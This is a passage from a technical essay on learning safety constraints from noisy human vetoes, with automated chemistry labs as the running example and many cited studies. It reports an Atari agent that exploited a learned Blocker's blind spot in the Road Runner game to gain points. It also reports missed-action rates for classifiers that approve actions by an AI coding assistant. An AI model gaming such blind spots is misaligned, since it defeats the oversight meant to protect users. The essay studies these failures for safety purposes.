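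A very flexible model can instead memorise individual decisions, including the wrong ones, and repeat them for similar proposals. When Zhu and colleagues trained a large image network end to end on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, whereas the accuracy of the linear classifier on ready-made features barely changed.

### Errors concentrated in one region

The formula for q assumes that a and b are the same for all experiments. Suppose a solvent becomes dangerous above 80 °C and almost no reviewer knows it. Above that temperature, a = 5% and b = 95%, so 1 − a − b is zero and q is 5% whatever the hazard. Reviewers also veto 5% of the experiments with a second, harmless solvent. The archive therefore has one veto for every 19 approvals in both cases, and no learning method can identify the dangerous solvent from those labels.

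Zhu and colleagues derive from this a limit on how well any method can do. They measure the information in the labels at each point by the ratio (q − 1/2)/(η − 1/2), which they call the relative signal strength and set to zero when it is negative. In the running example, the ratio is 0.8 everywhere. For a certain hazard in the region above 80 °C, it is zero. If regions where the ratio is zero can contain a fraction ε of all cases, then every learning method has some problem on which its error rate is at least ε/2 above the best possible. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves a similar lower bound, proportional to the noise level.

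An error rate over all proposals understates how serious this limit is. In the running example, a blind spot covering 5 of the 1,000 proposals can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but it could contain a tenth of the hazards.

Let a be the probability that reviewers veto a safe experiment and b the probability that they approve a hazardous one. If a + b exceeds 1 in some region, the classifier learns to rank safe experiments there as more dangerous than hazardous ones. With a = 10% and b = 95%, for example, a hazardous experiment has a 5% chance of being vetoed and a safe one has a 10% chance. The classifier can also misrank experiments from different regions when their error rates differ. Suppose reviewers have error rates of 10% for most experiments but veto a harmless reagent with an alarming name 60% of the time. An ordinary experiment with a 60% chance of being hazardous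 then has a 58% chance of being vetoed, so the classifier ranks the harmless reagent as more dangerous.

Errors that depend on the settings do less damage when reviewers are unsure about borderline cases than when they are confidently wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* describes a case in which both error rates are equal at each point and shrink with distance from the true boundary. A reviewer who hesitates over borderline doses but recognises extreme ones would fit this pattern. If the rates stay below one half and each dose is definitely either safe or hazardous, the veto probability still rises steadily across the true boundary and passes one half there.

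*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found errors concentrated in this way when it asked people whether an AI assistant could share particular pieces of their data to complete a task. Participants allowed unnecessary data to be shared about 38% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, and 78% of the time when they believed it was needed.

In the same study, a model trained on 7,563 of the participants' firmest decisions predicted held-out decisions with 85.1% accuracy. For privacy, it is reasonable to treat a person's own preference as the correct answer. But a model that predicted chemists' approvals equally well could reproduce all their shared misconceptions.

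Errors have a more predictable effect when they only block safe behaviour. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) train software agents using feedback on short stretches of behaviour. An evaluator marks a stretch unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe, and every moment in the stretch then gets that label. Safe moments can therefore be labelled unsafe, but never the reverse, so b is zero and a varies from place to place.

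With enough data and a separate estimate for each situation, the learned rule blocks every unsafe situation and any safe one that appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that behaviour that stays within the safety limit under the learned rule also stays within it under the true rule. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory that rejects a whole campaign because of one dangerous step and marks every step as vetoed. But it requires the estimates to be separate. In the earlier example of a safe band of fixed width, one false veto moved the whole band so that it included hazardous settings.

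### Learned blockers, from Atari games onwards

In their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, the Blocker, on human vetoes. The Blocker scored each proposed action from 0 to 1, and the team blocked every action that scored above a cut-off. To avoid missing catastrophes, they suggest starting with a very low cut-off, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

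In Pong, the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The human labelled about 20,000 situations in four hours, of which only 120 were catastrophes. Those labels were enough to train the Blocker because the rule was simple. It stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone, even by an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering it. The rule in Space Invaders, that the agent must not shoot its own barriers, was similarly easy to learn.

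Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An early version of the Blocker worked well until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker didn't intervene, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

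Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This twentyfold drop suggests that a little label cleaning can help a lot. But the paper does not separate missed catastrophes from needless blocks among the corrected labels, so it is unclear which kind of error had raised the death rate. The team also suspected that the Blocker had failed in the corner because the corner looked unlike the rest of the screen, which could happen even with perfect labels.

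The agent found the corner because it was searching for points, and the Blocker's blind spot happened to be a good place to get them. Laboratory software searching for yield would end up in a blind spot in the same way if the yields there were high.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues trained blockers on human decisions in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid water, and reported missed blocks and wrong blocks separately (*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, 2019). After 500 labelled steps from a conventional learning agent, the blocker caught 98% of the actions that the human would have blocked, but only 53% of its blocks were correct. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 100% and 78%. A blocker trained on labelled steps from an agent that planned with a model of its surroundings reached 100% on both measures.

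High scores on held-out decisions did not guarantee safety during training. A blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps caught at least 96% of the test cases, but the conventional agent still entered the water 157 times with it, compared with 188 times without it. The planning-based agent entered the water 22 times with a blocker and 100 times without one.

Everyday software now uses blockers. In March 2026, Anthropic, an AI developer, described an "auto mode" for its programming assistant, Claude Code, in which classifiers handle approvals that users would otherwise give by hand. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of actions that exceeded the user's wishes. The full system wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from just 52 examples.

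*StepSafe* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from both its false alarms and its missed harms. Adding lessons from its false alarms reduced premature interventions from 22.8% to 19.5% and increased interventions at exactly the harmful step from 26.9% to 29.7%. These are the monitor's own errors, though, and the experiment did not test the effect of wrong human labels.

Wrong labels in safety data can be mostly errors in one direction. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of safety classifiers for business software, used a stronger AI model to relabel the training data. The model changed about 21% of the labels, mostly correcting items wrongly labeled "failed", the equivalent of false vetoes.

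### Experiments that vary the two errors separately

Several recent studies add each kind of error at random and measure the effect, so they test scattered mistakes but not shared blind spots. Their results differ on which error is worse, mostly because each system uses its labels differently.

*GroundedGEO* (2026) examines a system that demotes unsupported content in AI-generated search rankings, and varies the labels over 1,950 cases. When the labels identified only 20% of the unsupported content, the system's measured suppression of manipulated entries fell from 0.223 to 0.017. When only 30% of the "unsupported" labels were correct, the rate of collateral harm to legitimate entries rose from zero to between 20% and 38%. Each type of error had a separate effect, as one would expect when a system acts on the labels directly.

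*AlphaRAD* (2026) found that changing up to 99% of the positive labels to negative, the equivalent of missed vetoes, had almost no effect on the performance of a model that reads chest X-rays, but changing negative labels to positive reduced it sharply. The training method caused this difference by shrinking the influence of the false negatives to roughly 1/420 of its normal size. A constraint classifier with an ordinary training objective would not have this protection against missed vetoes.

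Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, varied only false warnings. A language model played five simple grid games, received a warning after each dangerous step, and wrote itself safety rules between rounds. Gallego added false warnings after up to half of the safe steps. Average safety performance fell by 15%, though in two games it did not fall. The model had been told that warnings might be unreliable, and some of its rules required two warnings for the same action in the same place.

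Repetition worked here because dangerous steps always drew a warning, while safe steps drew one half as often even at the highest noise level. Noise did the most harm in the game with the subtlest hazard, where the score fell from 41 to 17 once 20% of safe steps drew false warnings. Gallego did not test missed warnings.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested the effects of missed and false stops on an agent that learned a simulated control task from emergency stops. The agent started from a partly trained policy and succeeded 99% of the time when the stops were accurate. It still succeeded 95% of the time when the simulated supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, but only 61% of the time when false stops were frequent enough to interrupt 99% of otherwise successful runs.

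The two noise levels aren't directly comparable, because one applies to each moment and the other to a whole run. Missed stops are also easier to tolerate in a continuous task than in a laboratory review. If a dangerous manoeuvre lasts 20 steps and the supervisor has a 90% chance of missing each one, there is still an 88% chance of at least one stop, whereas a hazardous experiment may get only one review.

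Pronovost and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the agent can observe. A missed stop weakens the average penalty for a bad action but lets the run continue. A false stop ends the run, so the agent also loses the data from every later step.

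## Which wrong vetoes come to light as a campaign goes on?

Most false vetoes go undiscovered as a campaign goes on because the vetoed experiment never runs, so the laboratory loses the data it would have produced, as it does with a false stop. A missed veto lets the experiment go ahead, which may reveal the hazard, but laboratories discover fewer missed vetoes than this would suggest.

### Apple tasting

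Computer scientists call this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting", after a problem that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner looks at one apple at a time and decides whether to taste it. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. In a laboratory, the apples are proposed experiments, and tasting one means approving and running it. Discarding a good apple is then a false veto, and tasting a rotten one is a missed veto.

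In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) ask how many mistakes the best learner must make over T proposals if one rule from a known class fits every outcome. Depending on the class, the number stays below a fixed limit, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T. The √T case results from one-sided feedback, since it disappears if the learner also finds out the truth about the proposals it rejects.

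The number of mistakes depends on which outcome is rare. If all settings are safe except one, the learner can approve everything until the hazard appears, and it makes at most one mistake. In a laboratory, that mistake could be an explosion. If all settings are hazardous except one, a learner that rejects everything never finds the safe one. For this case, Raman and colleagues give a strategy that rejects each setting the first √T times it comes up, where T is the number of proposals, and then tries it. Over 10,000 proposals, at most 100 settings can come up often enough to be tried. The strategy therefore makes at most 201 mistakes, about half of which could be hazardous runs. No learner can guarantee an average below 12.5 mistakes.

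For a finite list of candidate rules, Raman and colleagues' apple-tasting learner approves any experiment that at least one surviving candidate permits. SABRE, by contrast, approves only experiments that every surviving candidate permits. The apple-tasting learner never issues a false veto, so its only mistakes are running hazardous experiments. Suppose the possible doses are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the true limit is 6. If the proposals arrive in the order 10, 9, 8, 7, the learner runs all four hazardous doses before it has ruled out every limit above 6.

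An optimiser can choose the order in which it tries settings. If it started at a dose of 1 and worked upwards, it would run only one hazardous dose, 7. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) analyses learners that choose their own order. As the number of settings to classify, n, increases, the number of mistakes stays fixed, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly like √n, or grows in proportion to n.

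Their algorithm for the √n case repeatedly tries the setting that the most surviving candidate rules permit. It also drops any candidate that permits too few of the remaining settings, and once no candidates are left, it rejects everything it hasn't tried. With 1,000 settings and a simple class of rules, it drops candidates that permit 83 or fewer. If the true rule permits only 50 more settings, the algorithm may leave all 50 vetoed permanently, because looking for them could mean trying too many hazardous settings.

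A more general method, which Raman and colleagues credit to Helmbold and his co-authors, overrides vetoes at random. Suppose a learner would make at most M₊ missed vetoes and M₋ false vetoes if it always found out whether an experiment was hazardous. When it sees only the outcomes of approved experiments, the method overrides each of its vetoes with probability p = √(M₋/T). This produces at most pT = √(TM₋) overrides on average, all of which could be hazardous. Each of the M₋ errors also causes fewer than 1/p false vetoes on average before an override exposes it, which adds at most another √(TM₋). The expected total is therefore at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋).

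If T is 1,000 and M₋ is 10, p is 10%. In the running example, overriding 10% of the 140 vetoes would mean running about 14 more experiments. On average, 9.5 of them would be safe and expose false vetoes. The other 4.5 would be hazardous, nearly doubling the number of hazardous experiments from the 5 that reviewers already let through.

Chase and Mehalel (2024) prove in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner can do nearly as well without randomness when some rule fits every outcome. Randomness matters more when even the best rule is wrong k times. For the harder classes of rules, the number of mistakes over T rounds then grows roughly like k + √T with randomness and √(kT) without it. With k = 100 and T = 10,000, that is 200 mistakes with randomness and 1,000 without, ignoring constants and logarithms.

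All these totals count a lost experiment and a runaway reaction as one mistake each, so a strategy that minimises them may be unacceptable in a laboratory.

### Why false vetoes persist

Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested how people learn from one-sided feedback in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004). In their first experiment, 88 students played a computer game in which they chose whether to eat beans of various shapes and speckle counts. A good bean added 10 units of energy and a bad one took away 10, but students saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. They later classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. In a second experiment, some participants also saw what each rejected bean would have done, and for them the difference disappeared.

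The researchers' explanation is that people who wrongly think a bean is good will eat it and discover their mistake, while people who wrongly think it is bad will leave it alone, so they don't. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, a term that *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) traces to Denrell and March.

Severe penalties make the problem worse. When participants lost 10 points for a bad bean and gained only 2 for a good one, they accepted 63% of the beans, compared with 73% when they lost 2 and gained 10. Their knowledge of bad and good beans also differed more under the larger penalty. Reviewers of dangerous chemistry have good reason to be cautious, but their caution probably makes false vetoes last longer.

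A neural network shows the same bias without any human psychology. In *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) trained one on 18 good and 18 bad beans. With feedback on every bean, it classified all 36 correctly. With feedback only on the beans it ate, it recognised an average of 12.6 good beans and 17.5 bad ones. It also gave new beans lower ratings than it did with feedback on every bean (0.42 compared with 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1), so its mistaken avoidance had spread to beans it had never seen.

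A constraint classifier can also spread false vetoes to proposals that no reviewer has seen. Suppose reviewers see 20 proposals involving a harmless reagent with an alarming name, veto 12 and approve 8. The classifier estimates a veto probability of 60% and, with a cut-off of 50%, blocks every later proposal that uses the reagent. It may also block similar reagents that no reviewer has ever vetoed. The blocked proposals never reach a reviewer or a reactor, so the estimate never changes. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) shows that a model trained on one-sided feedback may never reach the best solution unless its designers correct for the missing outcomes.

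The error gets worse if the software records its own blocks as vetoes. After 80 more proposals, the archive would hold 92 vetoes and 8 approvals, and the estimate would rise to 92% although reviewers had made only 20 decisions. Eiser and colleagues simulated a mild version of this, in which the network treated every bean it avoided as weak evidence that the bean was bad. Its ratings of the avoided beans became more extreme, including its ratings of good beans it had misjudged. A laboratory can prevent this by storing the classifier's blocks separately from human decisions.

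In the reagent example, the archive already contains evidence against the 12 vetoes, because the 8 approved experiments ran safely. A classifier trained only on decisions doesn't use this evidence, but comparing each veto with the outcomes of similar approved experiments is an easy way to find suspect vetoes. The comparison works best for scattered errors. Reviewers in the running example approve 90% of safe experiments, so most false vetoes will resemble experiments that ran. If reviewers had vetoed all 20 reagent proposals, there would be no results to compare.

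### Why missed vetoes can stay hidden

A hazardous experiment may run many times before anything goes wrong, whereas the theory of apple tasting assumes that one taste reveals the truth. If a setting causes a visible incident in a fraction s of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no incident in n runs is (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 10%, the error has a 35% chance of still being hidden after 10 runs and a 10% chance after 22.

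| Chance of an incident per run | Still hidden after 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

In the running example, reviewers miss five hazardous experiments. If each causes an incident in 10% of runs and the laboratory runs each once, there is a 59% chance that none of them causes an incident. All five would then still be labeled safe when the campaign ends.

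Software searching for high yield returns to promising settings and abandons poor ones after a run or two. If a high-yield setting is hazardous, the hazard will probably come to light, but only after the laboratory has been exposed to it many times. A hazardous low-yield setting can stay in the archive as approved indefinitely, and a classifier will learn from that label.

Clean runs are also weaker evidence if they all took place under the same conditions. A reaction might run away only when the cooling water is warm, so 22 clean runs in January are little evidence that it is safe in July. Detailed measurements can reveal a problem sooner. If a reactor's temperature peaks 20 °C above the prediction but stays below its limit, an incident log records a clean run, but the temperature trace shows a discrepancy that should prompt a review of the approval.

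### Harm that appears later

Some hazards cause no visible incident during the run, even when the reaction is closely monitored. Suppose a reagent removes 0.02 mm of metal from a fitting in every run, and the fitting fails once it has lost 1 mm. The first 49 runs are clean and the fitting fails on the 50th. An analyst who assumed a constant chance of failure would lower their estimate of it with each clean run. After 49 runs, they would conclude with 95% confidence that the chance was below 6% per run, even though the next run was certain to fail.

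The failure might also happen during a different experiment. If the 50th run uses a harmless recipe in the same equipment, the archive will link the incident to that recipe. Reviewers may then start vetoing it, while the corrosive recipe keeps its 49 approvals.

Chronic exposure is even harder to trace. A small leak of solvent vapour might damage a technician's health over several years. By then the campaign is over, and every row in the archive ends in 0. More runs don't correct this error. The laboratory has to measure the damage or exposure directly, for instance by checking the thickness of the fitting or the concentration of vapour in the air. If it knows roughly how long harm takes to appear, it can also wait that long before counting a run as clean.

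### Do missed vetoes correct themselves?

In the bean game, participants mostly corrected their mistaken approvals. They ate fewer bad beans in each round, because a bad bean lost them a few points and the game went on. In a laboratory, people may discover a missed veto through the accident that the constraint was meant to prevent. That is tolerable if the accident is a blocked tube, but "self-correcting" is a poor description of an error that causes a fire.

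An incident doesn't automatically correct the software. A classifier trained only on reviewers' decisions keeps the mistaken approval in its training data until someone changes the label, and the original SafeOpt never withdraws a safety certificate.

People can also overgeneralize from an incident. Fazio and colleagues found that participants tended to classify new beans as bad even when the beans were equally similar to known good and known bad ones. This tendency remained when participants had seen the effect of every bean. Similarly, after an accident exposes a missed veto of one solvent, reviewers might veto a whole family of related solvents. Some of those vetoes would be false, and they could last because they would prevent the experiments that could reveal the error.

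### Testing a veto without running the full experiment

In some applications of apple tasting, the cautious choice provides the information. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a credit card company that learns whether a suspicious transaction is fraudulent only by investigating it. A laboratory can do something similar by treating a veto as a request for a safer test. It would then get results from at least some vetoed experiments as well as from the approved ones.

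Grant and Leslie also study how to choose which items to investigate. They use Thompson sampling, in which the software draws one plausible version of its model at random, weighted by how well each version fits the data, and acts as if it were true. Because a missed fraud costs more than an investigation, the software investigates nearly every transaction that looks clearly fraudulent, some uncertain ones, and very few that look clearly genuine. They prove that the extra cost, compared with knowing the true model from the start, grows no faster than √(dT log T), where d is the number of features describing each item. For vetoes, the equivalent is to test an experiment whenever the sampled model rates its hazard high enough to justify the cost of the test, which makes sense if the test is safe and cheap. The laboratory would then test even a reagent that reviewers have almost always rejected,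 which could reveal a false veto.

Simulation is the safest kind of test. If a chemist vetoes a reaction because it might release heat faster than the reactor can remove it, a model of the reaction can estimate both rates. But a model that leaves out an unknown side reaction will make an experiment look safe when the chemist was right to veto it.

A small-scale trial can reveal reactions that the model omits, but a mixture that is safe in the trial may not be safe in the full-size reactor. When every dimension of a vessel grows tenfold, its volume grows a thousandfold but its surface only a hundredfold, so each litre has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. A mixture that stays cool in a vial can therefore overheat uncontrollably in a flask. The trial should measure how much heat the reaction produces and how quickly, not just whether anything went wrong.

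A second reviewer can identify likely wrong vetoes without any equipment. Suppose this reviewer has the same 10% error rates as the first, makes mistakes independently, and examines the 140 vetoes in the running example. On average, the second reviewer would approve 85.5 of the 95 safe experiments and 4.5 of the 45 hazardous ones. Only 5% of the experiments the reviewers disagree on would be hazardous, compared with 32% of vetoed experiments chosen at random for overriding, so they are good candidates for a small-scale trial. But if both reviewers have learned to fear the same harmless reagent, they will both veto experiments that use it, and the second review won't reveal the mistake.

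## When does one missed veto outweigh many false ones?

Trials and second reviews take staff time, so a laboratory has to decide how to divide that time between checking vetoes, some of which are false, and checking approvals, some of which should have been vetoes. The decision depends on how serious each kind of error is and how often it happens.

### The cost rule

Let C_F be the cost of blocking a safe experiment and C_M the cost of running a hazardous one. Blocking experiment x is a mistake only if x is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − η(x))C_F. The expected cost of running x is η(x)C_M. Blocking is cheaper when η(x)C_M > (1 − η(x))C_F, which rearranges to

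η(x) > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version that also allows correct decisions to have costs.

With C_F = 1 and C_M = 99, the cut-off is 1%. A reviewer who applies it correctly will veto an experiment with a 2% chance of being hazardous, and 98% of such vetoes will be false. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. A high share of false vetoes therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are too cautious. (A classifier trained on the running example's vetoes would need a cut-off of 10.8% on veto probability to match, because of the reviewers' errors.)

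Both costs are differences between blocking an experiment and running it. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure such costs from different starting points, and recommends measuring gains and losses from the position just before the decision. The reviewer's hour then doesn't count, because the laboratory has spent it whatever the reviewer decides. The reagents that a veto saves reduce C_F.

The costs can also vary between experiments, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own cut-off. A reaction might give equally useful data in a 1 ml vial and a 10-litre vessel, but a runaway in the vessel would do far more damage, so the vessel needs a lower cut-off.

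### The break-even point

Reviewers in the running example make 95 false vetoes and 5 missed ones. The missed vetoes do more total harm when 5C_M exceeds 95C_F, which happens when a hazardous run is worse than losing 19 experiments. In general, the break-even ratio is a(1 − p)/(bp), where p is the fraction of proposals that are hazardous. If a and b are equal, the ratio is the number of safe proposals per hazardous one. In that case, with one hazard in 1,000 proposals, a missed veto would have to be as bad as 999 lost experiments for the totals to be equal.

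C_M is an average over hazardous runs, many of which may go well. If one in ten causes an incident, each incident has to be as bad as losing 190 experiments for C_M to reach 19.

How harmful a missed veto is relative to a false one also determines whether the reviewers' decisions are worth following. The table shows the total harm from errors over the 1,000 proposals, measured in lost experiments.

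| Cost of one hazardous run | Cut-off on η | Follow the reviewers | Run everything | Run nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 950 |
| 19 | 5% | 190 | 950 | 950 |
| 99 | 1% | 590 | 4,950 | 950 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2,595 | 25,000 | 950 |

The laboratory does best to follow the reviewers when one hazardous run is as bad as losing between about 2 and 171 experiments. Below that range, it would do better to run everything, since even a vetoed experiment has only a 32% chance of being hazardous. Above it, an approved experiment's 0.6% chance of being hazardous is too high, and the laboratory should stop running experiments until it has a more accurate way to review proposals.

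### Losses that end the campaign

The calculation assumes that the laboratory can absorb each loss and move on to the next proposal. If each of the five hazardous runs has a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the chance that one of them does is 41%. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which tests software agents that learn without resets, shows that the chance of avoiding an irreversible failure shrinks to zero over time if the risk at each step stays above some fixed positive value.

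Suppose the five hazardous runs fall at random points among the 855 safe experiments that reviewers approve. On average, the laboratory then loses 187 safe experiments to the campaign ending early, almost twice the 95 it loses to false vetoes, even if nobody is hurt and the equipment is free to replace. A missed veto puts the rest of the campaign at risk, so one in the first week can lose far more experiments than one on the last day.

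Averages per experiment can hide this kind of loss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a direct route or a safe one. The direct route earns an average of about 89 points per trip but carries a 1% risk that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. From 23 trips onwards, the safe route has the higher expected total because a destroyed robot earns nothing on later trips.

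Even the expected total can mislead if each setback takes a share of what is left. In another of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a player's wealth grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The expected wealth rises by 5% per round, but one head and one tail leave the player with 90% of the original sum, and almost every player ends up close to zero. A laboratory that loses part of its equipment in each accident could be in a similar position.

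Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, and so can try everything. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. They have the learner ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer. But if the mentor doesn't recognise a hazard, matching the mentor's performance doesn't protect the learner from it.

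Laboratory accidents can be irreversible. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robots that do chemistry, notes that unattended spills and breakages can lead to toxic exposure, fires and explosions, and that such accidents have killed people. It also warns that a robot's usual sensors can miss a dropped vial or a small spill. *Safe-SDL* (2026) observes that traditional laboratory safety assumes someone is present to notice and intervene. Automation removes that person, which can let a small accident grow, although it also leaves fewer people in the room to be hurt.

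### Where the optimiser goes after a missed veto

The break-even calculation counts each missed veto as one hazardous run, but an optimiser keeps returning to settings with high yields. If it runs a wrongly approved setting 20 times and each run has a 10% chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 88%.

The optimiser may also be more likely than chance to pick settings where the safety model is wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a related effect, the optimizer's curse, which it credits to Smith and Winkler. Choosing the option with the highest estimated value favours options whose estimates are too high, even if the estimates are right on average.

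Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how this kind of selection affects learned constraints. They simulated a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network, each with one requirement that a model had to learn, such as a minimum output or water pressure. They then added to each learned constraint a safety margin large enough to cover the model's error at about 90% of randomly chosen settings, and let an optimiser pick the cheapest setting that the constraint allowed.

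Adding the margin barely changed how often the optimiser's choices broke the true requirement. The rate stayed at 49% for the reactor, and fell from 37% to 35% for the plant and from 51% to 49% for the water network. In 30 further runs on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered at least 89.5% of random settings every time, but as few as 17% of the settings the optimiser chose.

The margin missed chosen settings mainly because of how the optimiser selected them, rather than because the model was worse near the boundary, where the best settings tend to be. Thind and colleagues compared the chosen settings with random ones equally close to the boundary. In almost every run the margin covered fewer of the chosen ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. When they pulled the optimiser towards a setting known to be safe, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

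These errors came from fitting models to simulations, not from human labels, but the result still suggests caution about the missed-veto rate b. Reviewers might miss 10% of the hazards in a random sample of proposals, while the optimiser concentrates its experiments on the settings they missed.

### How far one label spreads

The break-even point also depends on how many similar experiments the model applies each label to. If one missed veto leads the software to run ten similar hazardous experiments, the break-even harm from each hazardous run falls from 19 lost experiments to 1.9.

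But false vetoes spread in the same way. If each one also blocks ten safe experiments, the break-even point goes back up to 19. Spreading makes missed vetoes relatively worse only when approvals open more experiments than vetoes close, or when the extra blocked experiments matter less than the first. The second condition is often plausible, because the laboratory usually learns less from the tenth safe experiment in a region than from the first, while the tenth hazardous run can be just as dangerous.

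### A preference model that underestimates severe costs

A veto doesn't record how bad the expected outcome is, so a blocked tube and an explosion both enter the archive as a 1. Asking people which of two runs was safer may not solve this. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that the usual way of learning from such comparisons can underestimate rare, severe harms.

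The method they tested is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two hidden scores into the probability that a person prefers one option. If Ĉ(τ) is the estimated cost of run τ, the model sets

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ(τ₁) − Ĉ(τ₂))).

Training chooses costs that make the recorded preferences likely, and it also uses a safe or unsafe label for each run, with zero as the dividing line. The resulting model can rank the runs correctly but still get the size of the worst costs wrong. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth costs 200, so the average is 29. A model that scores the tenth run at 30 still ranks it last, but puts the average at 12. If the limit is 20, the system appears safe when it isn't.

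Li and colleagues expected this problem because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others, so a few runs have very high costs. They trained simulated robots on three navigation tasks. For each method, a program answered 20,000 queries using the true costs, which counted collisions.

| Task | Limit on average cost | True cost with the standard model | True cost with the modified model |
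|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box to a target | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press the correct button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the standard model, the learned cost settled close to its limit of zero in each task, while the true cost exceeded its limit by 20% to 35%. The modified model adds a "dead zone" that pushes the estimated costs of unsafe runs further above the limit. Comparing the models' accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate (82% against 80%), yet the robot trained with it exceeded the limit by more than a quarter.

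The underestimate was smaller in three tasks where robots had to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit, and in one of those the standard model kept the cost within its limit. The answers in all these experiments were correct, so this error would add to any error caused by missed vetoes. When Li and colleagues corrupted 30% of the preference labels in the target task, the modified model's estimated cost distribution was no closer to the truth than the standard model's.

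Preference models can also err towards caution. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a small example in which people label two kinds of response safe but consistently rank one as more harmful. With about five responses, the comparisons outweigh the labels, and the model assigns the more harmful kind a positive cost, marking it unsafe. Using comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee an error in either direction, and a laboratory would need to check the estimated size of its worst outcomes separately.

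### When false vetoes cost more

Many laboratory failures do little harm. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey, separates physical damage from fairly harmless failures such as a crashed simulation, which a search can tolerate many times. When a synthesis fails and gives no yield, one experiment-planning library records a bad score by default, according to Atlas' *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints*. If a hazardous run is as bad as two lost experiments, the 5 missed vetoes in the running example are equivalent to 10 lost experiments and the 95 false ones to 95. Running everything would then do slightly less harm than consulting the reviewers.

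Counting each false veto as one average experiment can also understate the harm. A laboratory may run a thousand experiments to find one good recipe, and most of the campaign's value is in that recipe. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* reports that the best design lay on the boundary of the feasible region in every real-world benchmark problem analysed. If safety limits behave the same way, the best experiments are the borderline cases, which reviewers are most likely to veto wrongly. Nobody runs a vetoed experiment, so the loss can last for the whole campaign. An isolated false veto may do little damage because a neighbouring setting works almost as well, but a cluster of them along the boundary could rule out every good recipe.

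Thind and colleagues' work gives some idea of how much caution can worsen an optimiser's results. Raising the margin's coverage target from 90% to 99% made them 20% to 26% worse with one type of model. With the other type, a neural network, the margin still missed its target by 3 to 23 percentage points.

Too much caution can stop a system from doing its job at all. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner had to reach a goal without touching an obstacle or leaving a square workspace. Random errors in the measured distances to these limits made it so cautious that it never arrived. It broke the limits only when the distances were exact but its model of its own speed was wrong. Li and colleagues tested the method of Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, which marks every moment of an unsafe stretch as unsafe. On the target task, it kept the cost at 8.2, well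 below the limit of 20, but scored only 5.8, while a robot trained on the true costs scored 23.5.

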